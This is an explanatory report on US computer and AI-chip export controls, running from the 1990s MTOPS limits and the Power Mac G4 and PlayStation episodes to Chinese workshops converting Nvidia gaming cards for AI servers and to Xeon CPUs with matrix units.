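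According to GAO's 1998 report, the 1995 study concluded that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would be too costly and would not work. President Clinton drew on the study when he announced new limits that October, and 7,000 became the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. The 1998 study listed military programs and the computers that had run them. GAO counted 172 programs that had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines above 20,000. The list did not prove that each program needed a machine that fast, since a slower one might have been enough.

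The second premise was the hardest to test. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked US security agencies which countries could use fast computers productively, and for what, but received few answers. The government therefore knew much more about the computers on sale than about what a foreign buyer could do with them.

John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, explained the third premise in the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999). He argued that officials could check where a product went if its maker sold 10 a month, but not if it sold 100,000 or a million. Hamre also questioned whether a computer's speed was a good measure of how dangerous it could be. He said American engineers had designed the stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, and that a slower computer only takes longer to do the same work.

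Larger machines were hard to track too. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer, without a license, to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, which later returned it. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, although some of those machines were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

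A buyer who could not get a fast computer could connect many slower ones. In its December 2000 report, GAO called the controls ineffective because they rated each machine separately. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force, and a research center in India, a Tier 3 country, had one.

The evidence about clusters came mainly from the Commerce Department's own technical advisers and from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory estimated that connecting computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The software was widely available, and universities around the world taught students how to program clusters. Livermore's analysts wrote that overlooking clusters led to "a false sense of security."

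However, a cluster performed worse than its total score implied, because its computers lost time distributing work and exchanging results. Commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel machines. Some problems could not be divided into parts, and some battlefield programs had to produce answers faster than a cluster could. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. Livermore thought this would be less of an obstacle in China and India, where skilled labor was cheap.

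GAO collected twelve ideas for better controls without judging whether they would work. One would have restricted networking equipment, but officials and companies said that manufacturers everywhere already made it. Another, from a Defense Department computing program, would have measured how fast a processor could read its main memory, which would single out traditional supercomputers. (The Commerce Department added a limit of this kind to its AI chip policy in January 2026.)

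The Commerce and Defense departments agreed that clusters and the MTOPS score were problems but declined to convene the expert panel that GAO recommended. In January 2001 Clinton said he favored ending controls on computer hardware, though a 1998 law required him to keep them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found his reasons inadequate, partly because the government had not assessed what other countries could do with faster machines. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

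### The Power Mac G4

Apple released the Power Mac G4 desktop computer on August 31, 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple’s 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450-megahertz model's score as 2,775 MTOPS, which was above the 2,000 limit for military buyers in Tier 3. Apple made a television commercial in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said the government had classified it as a weapon. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, said there were more than 50 countries to which the company could not export it.

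The G4's score was real, but the rest of Apple's story was mostly advertising. The government controlled the G4 as a civilian product with possible military uses. According to a White House fact sheet from July 1999, a company selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any Tier 3 buyer had to notify the Commerce Department, and agencies had 10 days to decide whether the sale needed a license. A civilian customer in China could therefore buy a G4 if no agency objected. Some gaming cards require similar notices today. The government had also announced the higher limit of 6,500 MTOPS two months before Apple released the computer, and that limit took effect early the next year. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* still described the restriction as a Pentagon ban.

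### PlayStations in Japan, Iraq and New York

Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 game console in Japan in March 2000. Japan's trade ministry put the console under export controls that month because its parts might be useful in weapons such as guided missiles, according to Chang (2000), in *Sony*. Exporters needed approval for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, which at 39,800 yen per console meant any shipment of two or more. Sony already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and its officials described the rules as little more than paperwork. Within days the ministry simplified the procedure. The trade minister called the console "a general-purpose product", according to Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000).

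That December, an American news site, citing a secret US intelligence report, said that Iraq had bought as many as 4,000 of the consoles, perhaps to connect them into a military supercomputer. Huffman (2000), in *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations*, interviewed specialists who doubted it. One pointed out that the console could not link processors in parallel as sold, and another said that Iraq's old missiles were too inaccurate for a better computer to help. No evidence of an Iraqi cluster emerged, and De Meo, in *An Old PlayStation 2 Urban Legend Wasn’t True*, treats the story as a legend. Huffman also reported that United Nations sanctions banned sales of computers to Iraq but left a gap by treating game consoles as toys.

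Ten years later, the US Air Force did build a supercomputer from consoles. The Condor Cluster in Rome, New York, contained 1,760 PlayStation 3 processors according to *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010), or 1,716 according to another Air Force article. According to Game Developer's *U.S. Air Force Creates Powerful Supercomputer Out Of PS3s*, it could perform 500 trillion operations per second and cost about $2 million, and the project's director estimated that an equivalent system built from ordinary computer parts would have cost 10 to 20 times as much. The Air Force planned to use it for research and for processing satellite images.

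Besides the consoles, Condor relied on 168 GPUs, 84 servers to coordinate the work, and two high-speed networks. According to GamesRadar+'s *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s*, Air Force engineers got older consoles directly from Sony because the newer model was unsuitable. Condor shows that a skilled team can turn game hardware into a useful military computer, but this team had a cooperative supplier and no need to hide its work.

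### Adjusted Peak Performance

The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP, which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the previous December. The new score counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific simulations use:

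APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak 64-bit rate, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. A computer with a total peak rate of one trillion operations per second therefore scores 0.9 with vector processors and 0.3 with others. The president reported to Congress that the formula was better at separating special-order supercomputers from readily available ones, according to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*.

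APP still applies to computers, but it measures AI hardware poorly because it is based on 64-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 gaming card, for example, does 64-bit arithmetic at only one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit rate.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Consumer hardware has again exceeded an export limit. The RTX 4090 gaming card passed the arithmetic limit for AI chips in the same month that the government set it. In the 1990s officials would probably have raised the limit, but this time they kept it and made exceptions for consumer chips.

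The gap between the best data center GPU and the best gaming card has widened, however. The data center GPU had about three times the TPP of the gaming card in 2022, and more than nine times by late 2026. One likely reason is that data center GPUs now bring in tens of billions of dollars a quarter, which gives Nvidia a strong reason to improve them first. In 2000, by contrast, industry experts told GAO that the world bought only about 300 traditional supercomputers a year, so makers of mass-market processors had far more sales to pay for new designs. Nvidia also gives its data center GPUs fast links that its current gaming cards lack, so a buyer can't make up the difference just by using more gaming cards.

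A widening gap helps the United States keep a lead in training the largest models, but it does much less to prevent uses that need a fixed amount of computing, as Hamre's stealth fighter example illustrates. A model that fits on one gaming card today will still run on that card after data center GPUs become ten times faster.

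## Gaming graphics cards converted for AI servers

Chinese AI companies have bought large numbers of Nvidia gaming cards since the United States restricted exports of the company's data center GPUs. Nvidia's partners build most of these cards for desktop PCs that hold one card and have plenty of space and airflow, so they fit badly in a server that holds eight. Workshops in China rebuild the cards in a narrower shape, sometimes with twice the memory. This can fix weaknesses in the board and cooler, but not in the chip itself.

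### A gaming card and a data center GPU of the same generation

The RTX 5090 and the B200, a data center GPU, both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The B200's speeds and memory size in the table come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The matrix rates are for 16-bit numbers with running totals kept in 32 bits, the usual setting for training.

| | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
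| Matrix rate (trillion operations/s) | 209.5 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 32 GB of GDDR7 | 192 GB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Links to other GPUs, both directions | 128 GB/s, through the PC's expansion slot | 1,800 GB/s, through NVLink |
| Error correction for the whole memory | Not advertised | Yes |
| Cooling | Its own fans | The server's fans or liquid |
| Width | Two to four slots | None; it lies flat on the server's board |

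The B200 has about 11 times the RTX 5090's matrix rate, 6 times its memory, 4.5 times its memory bandwidth and 14 times its link speed. Most of this gap is physical. Nvidia builds a B200 from two dies, each about as large as the RTX 5090's single die. The B200's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs thousands of connections inside the chip package, and a gaming chip doesn't have these connections. The RTX 5090 also has no NVLink connection.

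Error correction detects and repairs memory bits that flip by accident. A flipped bit in a game might spoil one pixel for a moment, but in a training run that lasts weeks it can damage the model without anyone noticing. GDDR7 chips repair some errors internally, which removes part of the risk.

Other differences are Nvidia's choice, as its workstation cards for engineers and film studios show. The best of these use the same chips as the best gaming cards. Nvidia sold its AD102 chip in both the $1,599 RTX 4090 and a $6,800 workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, according to Tom's Hardware's *$1,599 RTX 4090 Beats $6,800 RTX 6000 Ada in Content Creation*. The workstation card had slightly more working cores and a power limit of 300 watts instead of 450. NVIDIA's *RTX 6000 Ada Generation Graphics Card* lists 48 GB of memory with error correction, while the RTX 4090 had 24 GB.

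Nvidia also slows the gaming chip's arithmetic. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same chip and 96 GB of memory. The workstation card is 1.2 times as fast on 4-bit numbers, roughly what its extra cores would give it, but 2.4 times as fast on 16-bit numbers with 32-bit totals, the mode that training programs use. The remaining factor of two comes from Nvidia halving the speed of the gaming card's matrix units in that mode.

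Nvidia's driver, the software through which a computer controls its graphics card, also blocks direct transfers between gaming cards in the same server, so data must go through the computer's main memory. Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing removed the block with a modified driver. One-way transfers sped up from 31.5 to 56 GB/s, and the delay fell from 14.3 microseconds to 0.4. The team found that software similarly restricted transfers between servers. But transfers still can't exceed the speed of the slot. With the modified driver, the cards moved 111 GB/s in both directions combined, about a sixteenth of the B200's link speed.

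### The license that bars data center use

Nvidia also restricts gaming cards by contract. A GeForce card needs Nvidia's driver to work properly. Under Nvidia's driver license of February 2025, the GeForce version "is not licensed for datacenter deployment," and users may not offer commercial hosting with the driver or bypass its technical limits. Other Nvidia license terms for GeForce software make an exception for blockchain processing, which cryptocurrency farms run on their cards around the clock. Nvidia therefore probably aimed to protect its sales of data center GPUs more than to protect gaming cards from heavy use.

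The license covers the software, not the card, and it doesn't define a data center. If a customer breaks the terms, the license ends automatically and Nvidia can take the dispute to arbitration in California. That is a weak threat to a Chinese workshop that never signed a supply contract with Nvidia and sells to customers who don't advertise what they run. When Tom's Hardware reported on a conversion line in 2025, it had not seen Nvidia investigate such operations.

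The license terms seem to restrain organizations that work openly. Luo and colleagues blame the terms for the lack of a public rental market in RTX 5090s, and they withheld the details of one driver change for the same reason. A company that runs the cards privately for its own products faces neither problem. The US government can't enforce a contract between Nvidia and its customers, so the license adds little to the export rules.

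### What the workshops change

A typical RTX 4090 can take up to four slots in a computer, and many RTX 5090s are just as bulky. To convert a card, workers or machines move the graphics processor and memory chips from the original board to a new one. They then add a two-slot cooler with a blower, a fan that pushes air along the card and out of the back of the case. Khan, in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090*, describes a largely automated line that tested each card before taking it apart and again before packing it.

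The narrower card lets a buyer fit about twice as many GPUs in the same space and spend less per GPU on servers, CPUs and network equipment. Blowers also suit crowded servers because they carry the heat out of the case. Nvidia's own version of the RTX 5090 is only two slots wide, but its fans leave hot air inside the case, which may be why the workshops convert it too. The new board also moves the power connector to the end of the card. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* notes that this makes cables easier to route in a server rack.

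These changes don't make the processor faster. A converted RTX 5090 does matrix arithmetic at the same rate as an unconverted card and has the same slow links, and Nvidia's limit on its training arithmetic still applies.

Extra memory makes a larger difference. Some workshops increase an RTX 4090's memory from 24 GB to 48 GB by using a longer board with memory chips on both sides. According to Hardware Corner's *First Teardown*, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 19.1 GB at 4 bits and one with 70 billion takes up 38.9 GB, so the larger model fits only on the modified card. (Both files exceed 4 bits per weight, mainly because they also store scale factors.) The extra memory also helps a company serve more users with the smaller model. After loading it, the original card has about 5 GB left for users' key-value caches and the modified card has about 29 GB, so the modified card can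 hold roughly six times as many conversations of the same length.

The added chips increase the memory's size without making it faster. At about 1,000 GB/s, the 70-billion-parameter model can't exceed 26 tokens per second for one user, which is still faster than people read.

The card that Hardware Corner describes stayed at about 70°C under load, but its fan reached 65 decibels, far too loud for a desk. Its processor may have come from a used card, it had no official warranty, and quality can vary between workshops. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation with interviews in Hong Kong and mainland China, found small independent repair shops that salvaged processors from dead boards and gave them more memory than Nvidia's official products had.

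### How converted cards perform

Independent tests of converted cards are scarce. The most detailed is *Testing the 4090 48GB* by the blogger main-horse, who had temporary remote access to a server with seven of the 48 GB cards. The extra memory was real, and the cards worked with Nvidia's standard driver. One card reached 170.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 3% above the RTX 4090's official rate for training arithmetic.

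In inference, the card generated 61 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. It read memory at about nine tenths of its peak rate, so the conversion had slowed it little, if at all. With a 13-billion-parameter model it generated 36 tokens per second, compared with 32 for the RTX 6000 Ada, Nvidia's official 48 GB workstation card with the same chip. In image generation it was about 4% slower than an ordinary RTX 4090, which main-horse attributed to different software settings.

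There is less evidence on training. Main-horse also fine-tuned an image generator, which means training a finished model further on new examples, and found the results identical to those from the workstation card, but lost access before recording the details. According to a later correction to the post, the first tests missed that the modified driver for direct transfers does not work on these cards. This makes them less suitable for jobs that need several cards to exchange data.

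Tests of ordinary gaming cards give some indication of how converted cards perform, since conversion leaves the processor unchanged. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) compared RTX 4090s with A800s, the data center GPUs that Nvidia made for China in 2022. It tested fine-tuning of language models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In one test the A800 platform processed 14,217 tokens per second, about five times the RTX 4090 platform's 2,875. The A800's peak rate for training arithmetic is less than twice as high, so the gaming cards' slow links and limited memory probably account for most of the difference. A larger job used 36.5 GB on the A800s. The study gives no result for that job on the gaming cards, presumably because it did not fit in their 24 GB of memory. It might have fit on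 a card converted to 48 GB.

The Tsinghua team also trained a language model from scratch on RTX 5090s, because American policy and high prices had put Blackwell data center GPUs out of its reach. The team used 24 cards and later 96, with eight in each server. The model has 2 billion parameters, and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens took 17.6 days. It scored higher overall than Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. With 24 cards, each card sustained 238 trillion operations per second, 73% of the peak for the team's mix of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The rate per card fell to 192 trillion with 96 cards, partly because the cards spent more of their time exchanging results.

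Luo and colleagues estimate that the computing cost about $6,900 and that an RTX 5090 does 2.7 times as much training arithmetic per dollar as an H200. The comparison favors the gaming card because it uses the team's own cost of owning each RTX 5090 over five years, 31 cents an hour, but a commercial rental price of $4 an hour for the H200. If the RTX 5090's hourly cost were doubled, it would still do about a third more arithmetic per dollar. The team chose a model small enough for 32 GB cards, and the advantage would shrink or disappear with a model that needed to pass much more data between cards.

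### Evidence on the number of conversions

Nobody has published a reliable count of converted cards. Reports of the conversions draw mainly on videos, visits by enthusiasts and anonymous sources, and most describe a single workshop at one point in time.

Conversions of the RTX 4090 became widely known in late 2023, after BIS placed the card under export controls. Windows Central's *Chinese GPU recycling factories have a workaround* cites a forum user who reported visiting a factory and seeing workers remove the cards' processors and memory. A figure of about 4,000 RTX 4090s in one factory in December 2023 also circulated, but the Windows Central article gives no count to support it.

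Better evidence that Chinese data centers installed such cards in large numbers came in 2025, when some data centers began selling theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, citing the trade publication DigiTimes Asia, reports that several companies held large stocks of 48 GB cards and were refurbishing them for resale. The cards cost 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (about $2,700 to $5,500) each. The companies were using less than 20% of their capacity, but a data center needed to use more than 70% to make a profit. The sales suggest that these operators had bought more gaming cards than they could use, or that they could rent the cards out only at a loss.

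A video from the same year showed RTX 5090s on a production line with robotic arms and automated soldering. Khan estimated from the video that the company had probably converted thousands. By January 2026, sellers on Chinese shopping sites were also offering blower versions of cheaper cards, according to GSMinfo's *Китайські майстри переробляють ігрові RTX 50-ї серії під сервери*. A converted RTX 5090 cost about $4,150, an RTX 5080 about $1,290, and an RTX 5060 Ti with 16 GB about $570. Workshops would have little reason to convert a card as modest as the RTX 5060 Ti unless buyers wanted almost any GPU with enough memory for a small model.

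In October 2026 the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC published footage of a larger operation. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the video shows hundreds of cards from several manufacturers, some in pieces and others being tested. The cards still had the standard 32 GB. Tom's Hardware guessed in *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* that such factories together convert thousands of cards a day. That is hard to reconcile with other reporting. Even two thousand a day would be 730,000 a year, and Chinese technology companies bought just over a million gaming and workstation cards of all kinds in 2026, including two popular workstation models, according to *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Financial Times investigation. The factories may reach such a rate at times, but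 they probably can't sustain it.

The Financial Times figure isn't a count of conversions either, because companies can use workstation cards without modifying them. Buyers use the cards for simpler jobs such as prefill, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, and they like Nvidia's CUDA software, which their engineers already know.

How the RTX 5090s reach China is unclear. Nvidia does not officially sell them there, although the rules would allow exports after notice to BIS. In *NVIDIA's "Banned" RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China*, Zuhair points to Malaysia and Singapore as common routes for restricted hardware, but the article's main evidence is a Reddit photograph of pallets. GamersNexus spoke with a buyer in the United States who stripped cards and shipped the processors to Chinese companies. The license requirement that BIS extended to Malaysia and Singapore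 in November 2026 may make it harder to ship cards through those countries.

### Three gaming cards made for China

Nvidia has designed three slower versions of its top gaming cards for Chinese customers. The tensor core figure for the RTX 4090 D comes from the comparison site ChipVersus.

| Card | Released | Cuts in arithmetic | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | Late 2023 | 456 tensor cores instead of 512 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
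| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | Matrix rate reduced by 29% | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | August 2025 | Same as the RTX 5090 D | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D by disabling 11% of the original card's cores, just enough to bring it under the TPP limit. It left the memory unchanged, so workshops could double it as they did on the full card. Disabling cores slows games as well as AI, whereas the cut to the RTX 5090 D affects only matrix arithmetic, which most games use lightly.

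The reason for the v2 is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware France's *Nvidia humilié ?* reports that the United States stopped sales of the RTX 5090 D by tightening its rules soon after the card went on sale. But BIS did not change the published TPP limit. The April 2025 order on the H20 and chips with similar bandwidth doesn't explain the v2 either, since the RTX 5090 D has less than half the H20's memory bandwidth and much slower links. Nvidia may have received more specific instructions, or it may have cut the memory to avoid another restriction. The design suggests that memory was the concern, since Nvidia didn't reduce the card's arithmetic performance.

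For a single user running the 32-billion-parameter model that takes up 19.1 GB, the slower memory lowers the maximum speed from about 94 to 70 tokens per second. The smaller memory also reduces the space left for caches from about 13 to 5 GB. Peddie concludes in *Second best not good enough, says China* that the reductions made the card unsuitable for serious AI work. However, Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* reports that AI developers were using the card, and Tom's Hardware France cites reports that some Chinese companies had the memory doubled to 48 GB. That would more than reverse Nvidia's cut in capacity but would not restore the lost bandwidth.

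### Beijing's import ban and what followed

In May 2026 the Chinese government reportedly blocked the RTX 5090 D v2, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times, citing a document and two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Chinese customs added the card to its list of banned goods on May 15. President Trump's delegation, which included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left Beijing the same day. HKEPC separately reported that customs had told card makers and logistics companies it would not approve imports. Nvidia had no warning, according to Peddie.

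Card makers received no reason for the ban. Some in the industry suspected that Beijing disliked a deliberately weakened product being sold at a premium. Others connected the ban to the campaign for domestic chips. The second explanation fits the government's other decisions better, since Beijing had already discouraged companies from buying the H200 data center GPU, which Washington was willing to license. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times described the ban as closing a back channel to Nvidia's latest technology. However, the ban left the RTX 5080 on sale, and Asia Times describes that card as several times faster than the best Chinese graphics card.

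Colorful, a Chinese company that makes graphics cards with Nvidia's chips, showed a new RTX 5090 D v2 at a trade fair in Taiwan in June. It said that China had not banned the card and that it was still producing and selling it, according to *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026). Colorful had an interest in reassuring customers, and it could have been using chips already in the country. Nvidia has since complained of "China's own limit on US imports", which supports the reports of import restrictions but does not confirm this particular one.

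Demand for such cards continued after the ban. China's output of AI chips more than doubled in 2026, but the Financial Times put the year's domestic supply at up to 3.5 million chips and demand at far more than 5 million. By October the cheapest RTX 5090 in American shops cost more than $7,000, compared with a list price of $1,999. Peddie mentions illegal sales in China at 91,999 yuan, or about $13,500.

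Large buyers have turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that needs no conversion. It has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. The card complies with US export rules and has more memory than any well-documented gaming-card conversion. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the three companies ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference.

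Nvidia expects to deliver the first commercial orders in early 2027. It has told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, so many buyers may still have to rely on converted gaming cards. Beijing could also block the new card. An executive at a large Chinese technology company said regulators were asking firms whether they really needed it, according to 聯合新聞網's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, a Taiwanese summary of the Financial Times report. The executive expected the firms to say yes.

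## Server and desktop CPUs with built-in matrix units

A server full of graphics cards still needs a CPU to run its operating system and supply the cards with data. Since 2023, Intel's Xeon server CPUs have had built-in matrix units, so they can run a language model alone or share the work with a graphics card. On paper, some of them exceed the thresholds in 3A090, the US control entry for advanced AI chips, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably didn't have CPUs in mind when it wrote it.

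### From vectors to tiles

A basic CPU instruction adds or multiplies one pair of numbers, while a vector instruction does the same to many pairs at once. Intel widened its vector instructions over the years, and its AVX-512 instructions work on 512 bits at a time, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers or sixty-four 8-bit numbers. Intel later added instructions for multiplying low-precision numbers and summing the products, an operation that neural networks require, in a single step.

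Vector instructions make poor use of the numbers they load. Multiplying two rows of 64 numbers takes 128 inputs and gives only 64 products. In a matrix multiplication, every row of the first matrix meets every column of the second, so a processor can use each input many times. Intel's matrix unit, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), takes advantage of this. According to Intel, each core has eight two-dimensional registers called tiles, which hold 1 kilobyte each, and a multiplier attached to them. WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations* gives the one operation that the multiplier performs:

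C ← C + A × B

With 8-bit numbers, tile A holds 16 rows of 64 numbers and tile B holds 64 rows of 16. Tile C holds the 256 running totals at 32 bits each. One instruction therefore does 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 multiply-and-add steps, or 32,768 operations, on 2,048 inputs. It occupies the multiplier for 16 clock cycles, so each core averages 2,048 operations per cycle. With 16-bit numbers, the rate is half that. Intel (2022) presents the 8-bit format as suitable for inference and the 16-bit format as accurate enough for most training.

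*CoX-MoE* (2026), a design for splitting models between CPUs and GPUs, estimates that the first Xeons with AMX peak at about 144 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The same chips reach about 18 trillion with AVX-512, while Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada workstation card reaches 364 trillion. Programs often fall well short of the CPU's peak. In *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, OmoriYu (2025) measured matrix multiplication 11.7 times as fast with AMX as with AVX-512 on one core, but only twice as fast on 112 cores. OmoriYu suggests that clock speeds and software optimization explain the difference.

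Not every new CPU has a matrix unit. Intel's ordinary desktop processors rely on vector instructions, and so do the Xeon 6+ server chips it launched in 2026. The Xeon 6+ chips have up to 288 small cores, but an Intel spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that they support nothing beyond AVX2, the 256-bit generation before AVX-512. Intel designed them for customers who run many ordinary programs at once.

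### Reasons to run a model on a CPU

The main attraction of server CPUs is that they can use large amounts of memory that costs much less per gigabyte than the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on data center GPUs. Intel's *Performance Index*, a collection of the company's test setups, includes a server with two 128-core Xeon 6980P processors and 1,536 GB of memory. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, would fit in that memory at 16 bits per weight.

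A CPU also avoids the delay of sending data to a second chip. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that this delay matters most in inference, where users expect quick replies. They add that it is harder to write code that hands calculations to a separate accelerator than code that does them on the CPU. Some buyers can't get enough GPUs, and they already have CPUs in their servers.

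The disadvantage is speed. With the fastest memory listed in Supermicro's *CPU Information*, a Xeon 6980P can read about 845 GB per second through its 12 memory channels, which is less than half the bandwidth of an RTX 5090 gaming card and about a quarter of an H100's. Since a processor must read the model's weights for every token it generates, the Xeon can generate at most about 53 tokens per second for one user of a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A typical desktop computer, with two memory channels, reads about 100 GB per second and is limited to about six tokens per second.

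Long prompts and large numbers of users are a bigger problem because they require a lot of arithmetic. An H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about seven times as fast as the first AMX Xeons. Newer Xeons have narrowed the gap, but one of them, the 6980P, has a recommended price of $13,955 and a power rating of 500 watts. Intel used models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters in one set of its own generative AI tests. Slow arithmetic is an even bigger problem for training, and CSET's researchers knew of no one using CPUs mainly to train new models.

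The CSET study cites two cloud companies as examples of inference on CPUs. Alibaba Cloud, a leading Chinese provider, advertised Intel's fifth-generation Xeons as a workable alternative to dedicated AI chips, but the advertisement doesn't show how many customers took up the offer. Naver, a South Korean company, was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons as the main hardware, though only for certain AI applications. More recently, Intel has emphasized a different role for its CPUs, which is coordinating the work of AI agents. Its announcement of the Xeon 6+ (Intel, 2026) described the Xeon as the "control plane" for these agents and gave more details of a new data center GPU.

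### Sharing a large model between a CPU and one graphics card

CPUs are most useful for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few groups of weights, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, needs more than 300 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight but reads only about 18.5 GB of weights per token. An operator can therefore keep the experts in the CPU's large memory and put the parts that every token uses on a graphics card.

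When a token needs an expert stored in the CPU's memory, the system can either run the expert on the CPU or copy it to the graphics card first. *CoX-MoE* compares a first-generation AMX Xeon with an RTX 6000 Ada. An expert with 40 million weights occupies 20 MB at 4 bits, which the Xeon reads from memory in about 0.07 milliseconds. Copying it to the card through the expansion slot takes about 0.6 milliseconds, so the CPU finishes the calculation for a single token long before the copy arrives. If 4,000 tokens of a long prompt need the same expert, the arithmetic takes the CPU at least 2.2 milliseconds, while the card needs about 1.5 milliseconds, including the copy.

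The best choice therefore changes from moment to moment. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes Apex, a program that assigns each expert to a processor as the model runs. It counts the tokens waiting for the expert and measures how long CPU calculation, GPU calculation and copying take on that machine. Apex kept its advantage at every GPU memory size tested in the paper.

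Apex builds on KTransformers, an open-source program from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In February 2025 its developers published speeds for a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 on a server with an RTX 4090 D, the gaming card that Nvidia slowed down for China. The system generated about 9 tokens per second with one 32-core Xeon and about 12 with two. It processed prompts at about 54 tokens per second with one Xeon, and a version that used AMX reached about 255 with two. At those speeds, processing a 10,000-token document takes about three minutes on the one-CPU system and 40 seconds on the two-CPU system with AMX.

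Nine tokens per second is faster than most people read, but slow for a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Holding the same weights entirely in graphics memory would take more than a dozen RTX 4090 D cards. US rules allowed Nvidia to sell that card to China without notifying the government, so a buyer there could use one card, a server CPU and enough memory to run one of the best open models of early 2025 for a single user. A company with thousands of users would still want data center GPUs, because different users' tokens need different experts and the CPU would soon be too slow for the arithmetic.

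Software remains an obstacle. AMX reaches its peak only when one of the two matrices has a special packed layout. According to *HiNa-MoE* (2026), KTransformers and Intel's software convert the weights to this layout in advance, but standard GPU libraries can't read it. That makes it awkward to move an expert to the graphics card when the card would be faster. *HiNa-MoE* proposes a way to use AMX with weights stored in the ordinary layout, which both processors can read.

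### The CSET study of 2024

BIS wrote its chip rules for AI accelerators, but the entry covers any integrated circuit with "one or more digital processing units" that reaches the performance thresholds. A note lists kinds of chips that the entry includes, such as GPUs, neural processors and vision processors. The list omits CPUs, although BIS named them in a much lighter control that it updated at the same time.

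Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Brian Love at CSET concluded that BIS either had not meant to cover CPUs or had not expected them to reach the thresholds for years. As written, they argued, the rule covers a CPU that is fast enough. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (2024) reported their study on August 27 of that year. (Feldgoise and Dohmen also consulted for a law firm on semiconductor policy, as the study discloses.)

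The researchers analyzed more than 900 AI chip products. Among the CPUs, they found 13 Intel Xeons that appeared eligible for license exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which lets a company export a chip after notifying BIS. They also found four chips that might need a full license for China: Tesla's D1 and three versions of the Prodigy, from the startup Tachyum.

Those four mattered little in practice. Tachyum had announced the Prodigy but was not yet selling it, and Tesla designed the D1 for its own training supercomputer. The Xeons were mass-produced server parts with buyers across China, so the rule's practical effect depended mainly on them.

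### Scoring a 128-core Xeon

Makers of AI accelerators advertise their chips' operations per second, but CPU makers rarely do. CSET therefore calculated the figure from a CPU's specifications:

operations per second = operations per core per cycle × cores × clock rate

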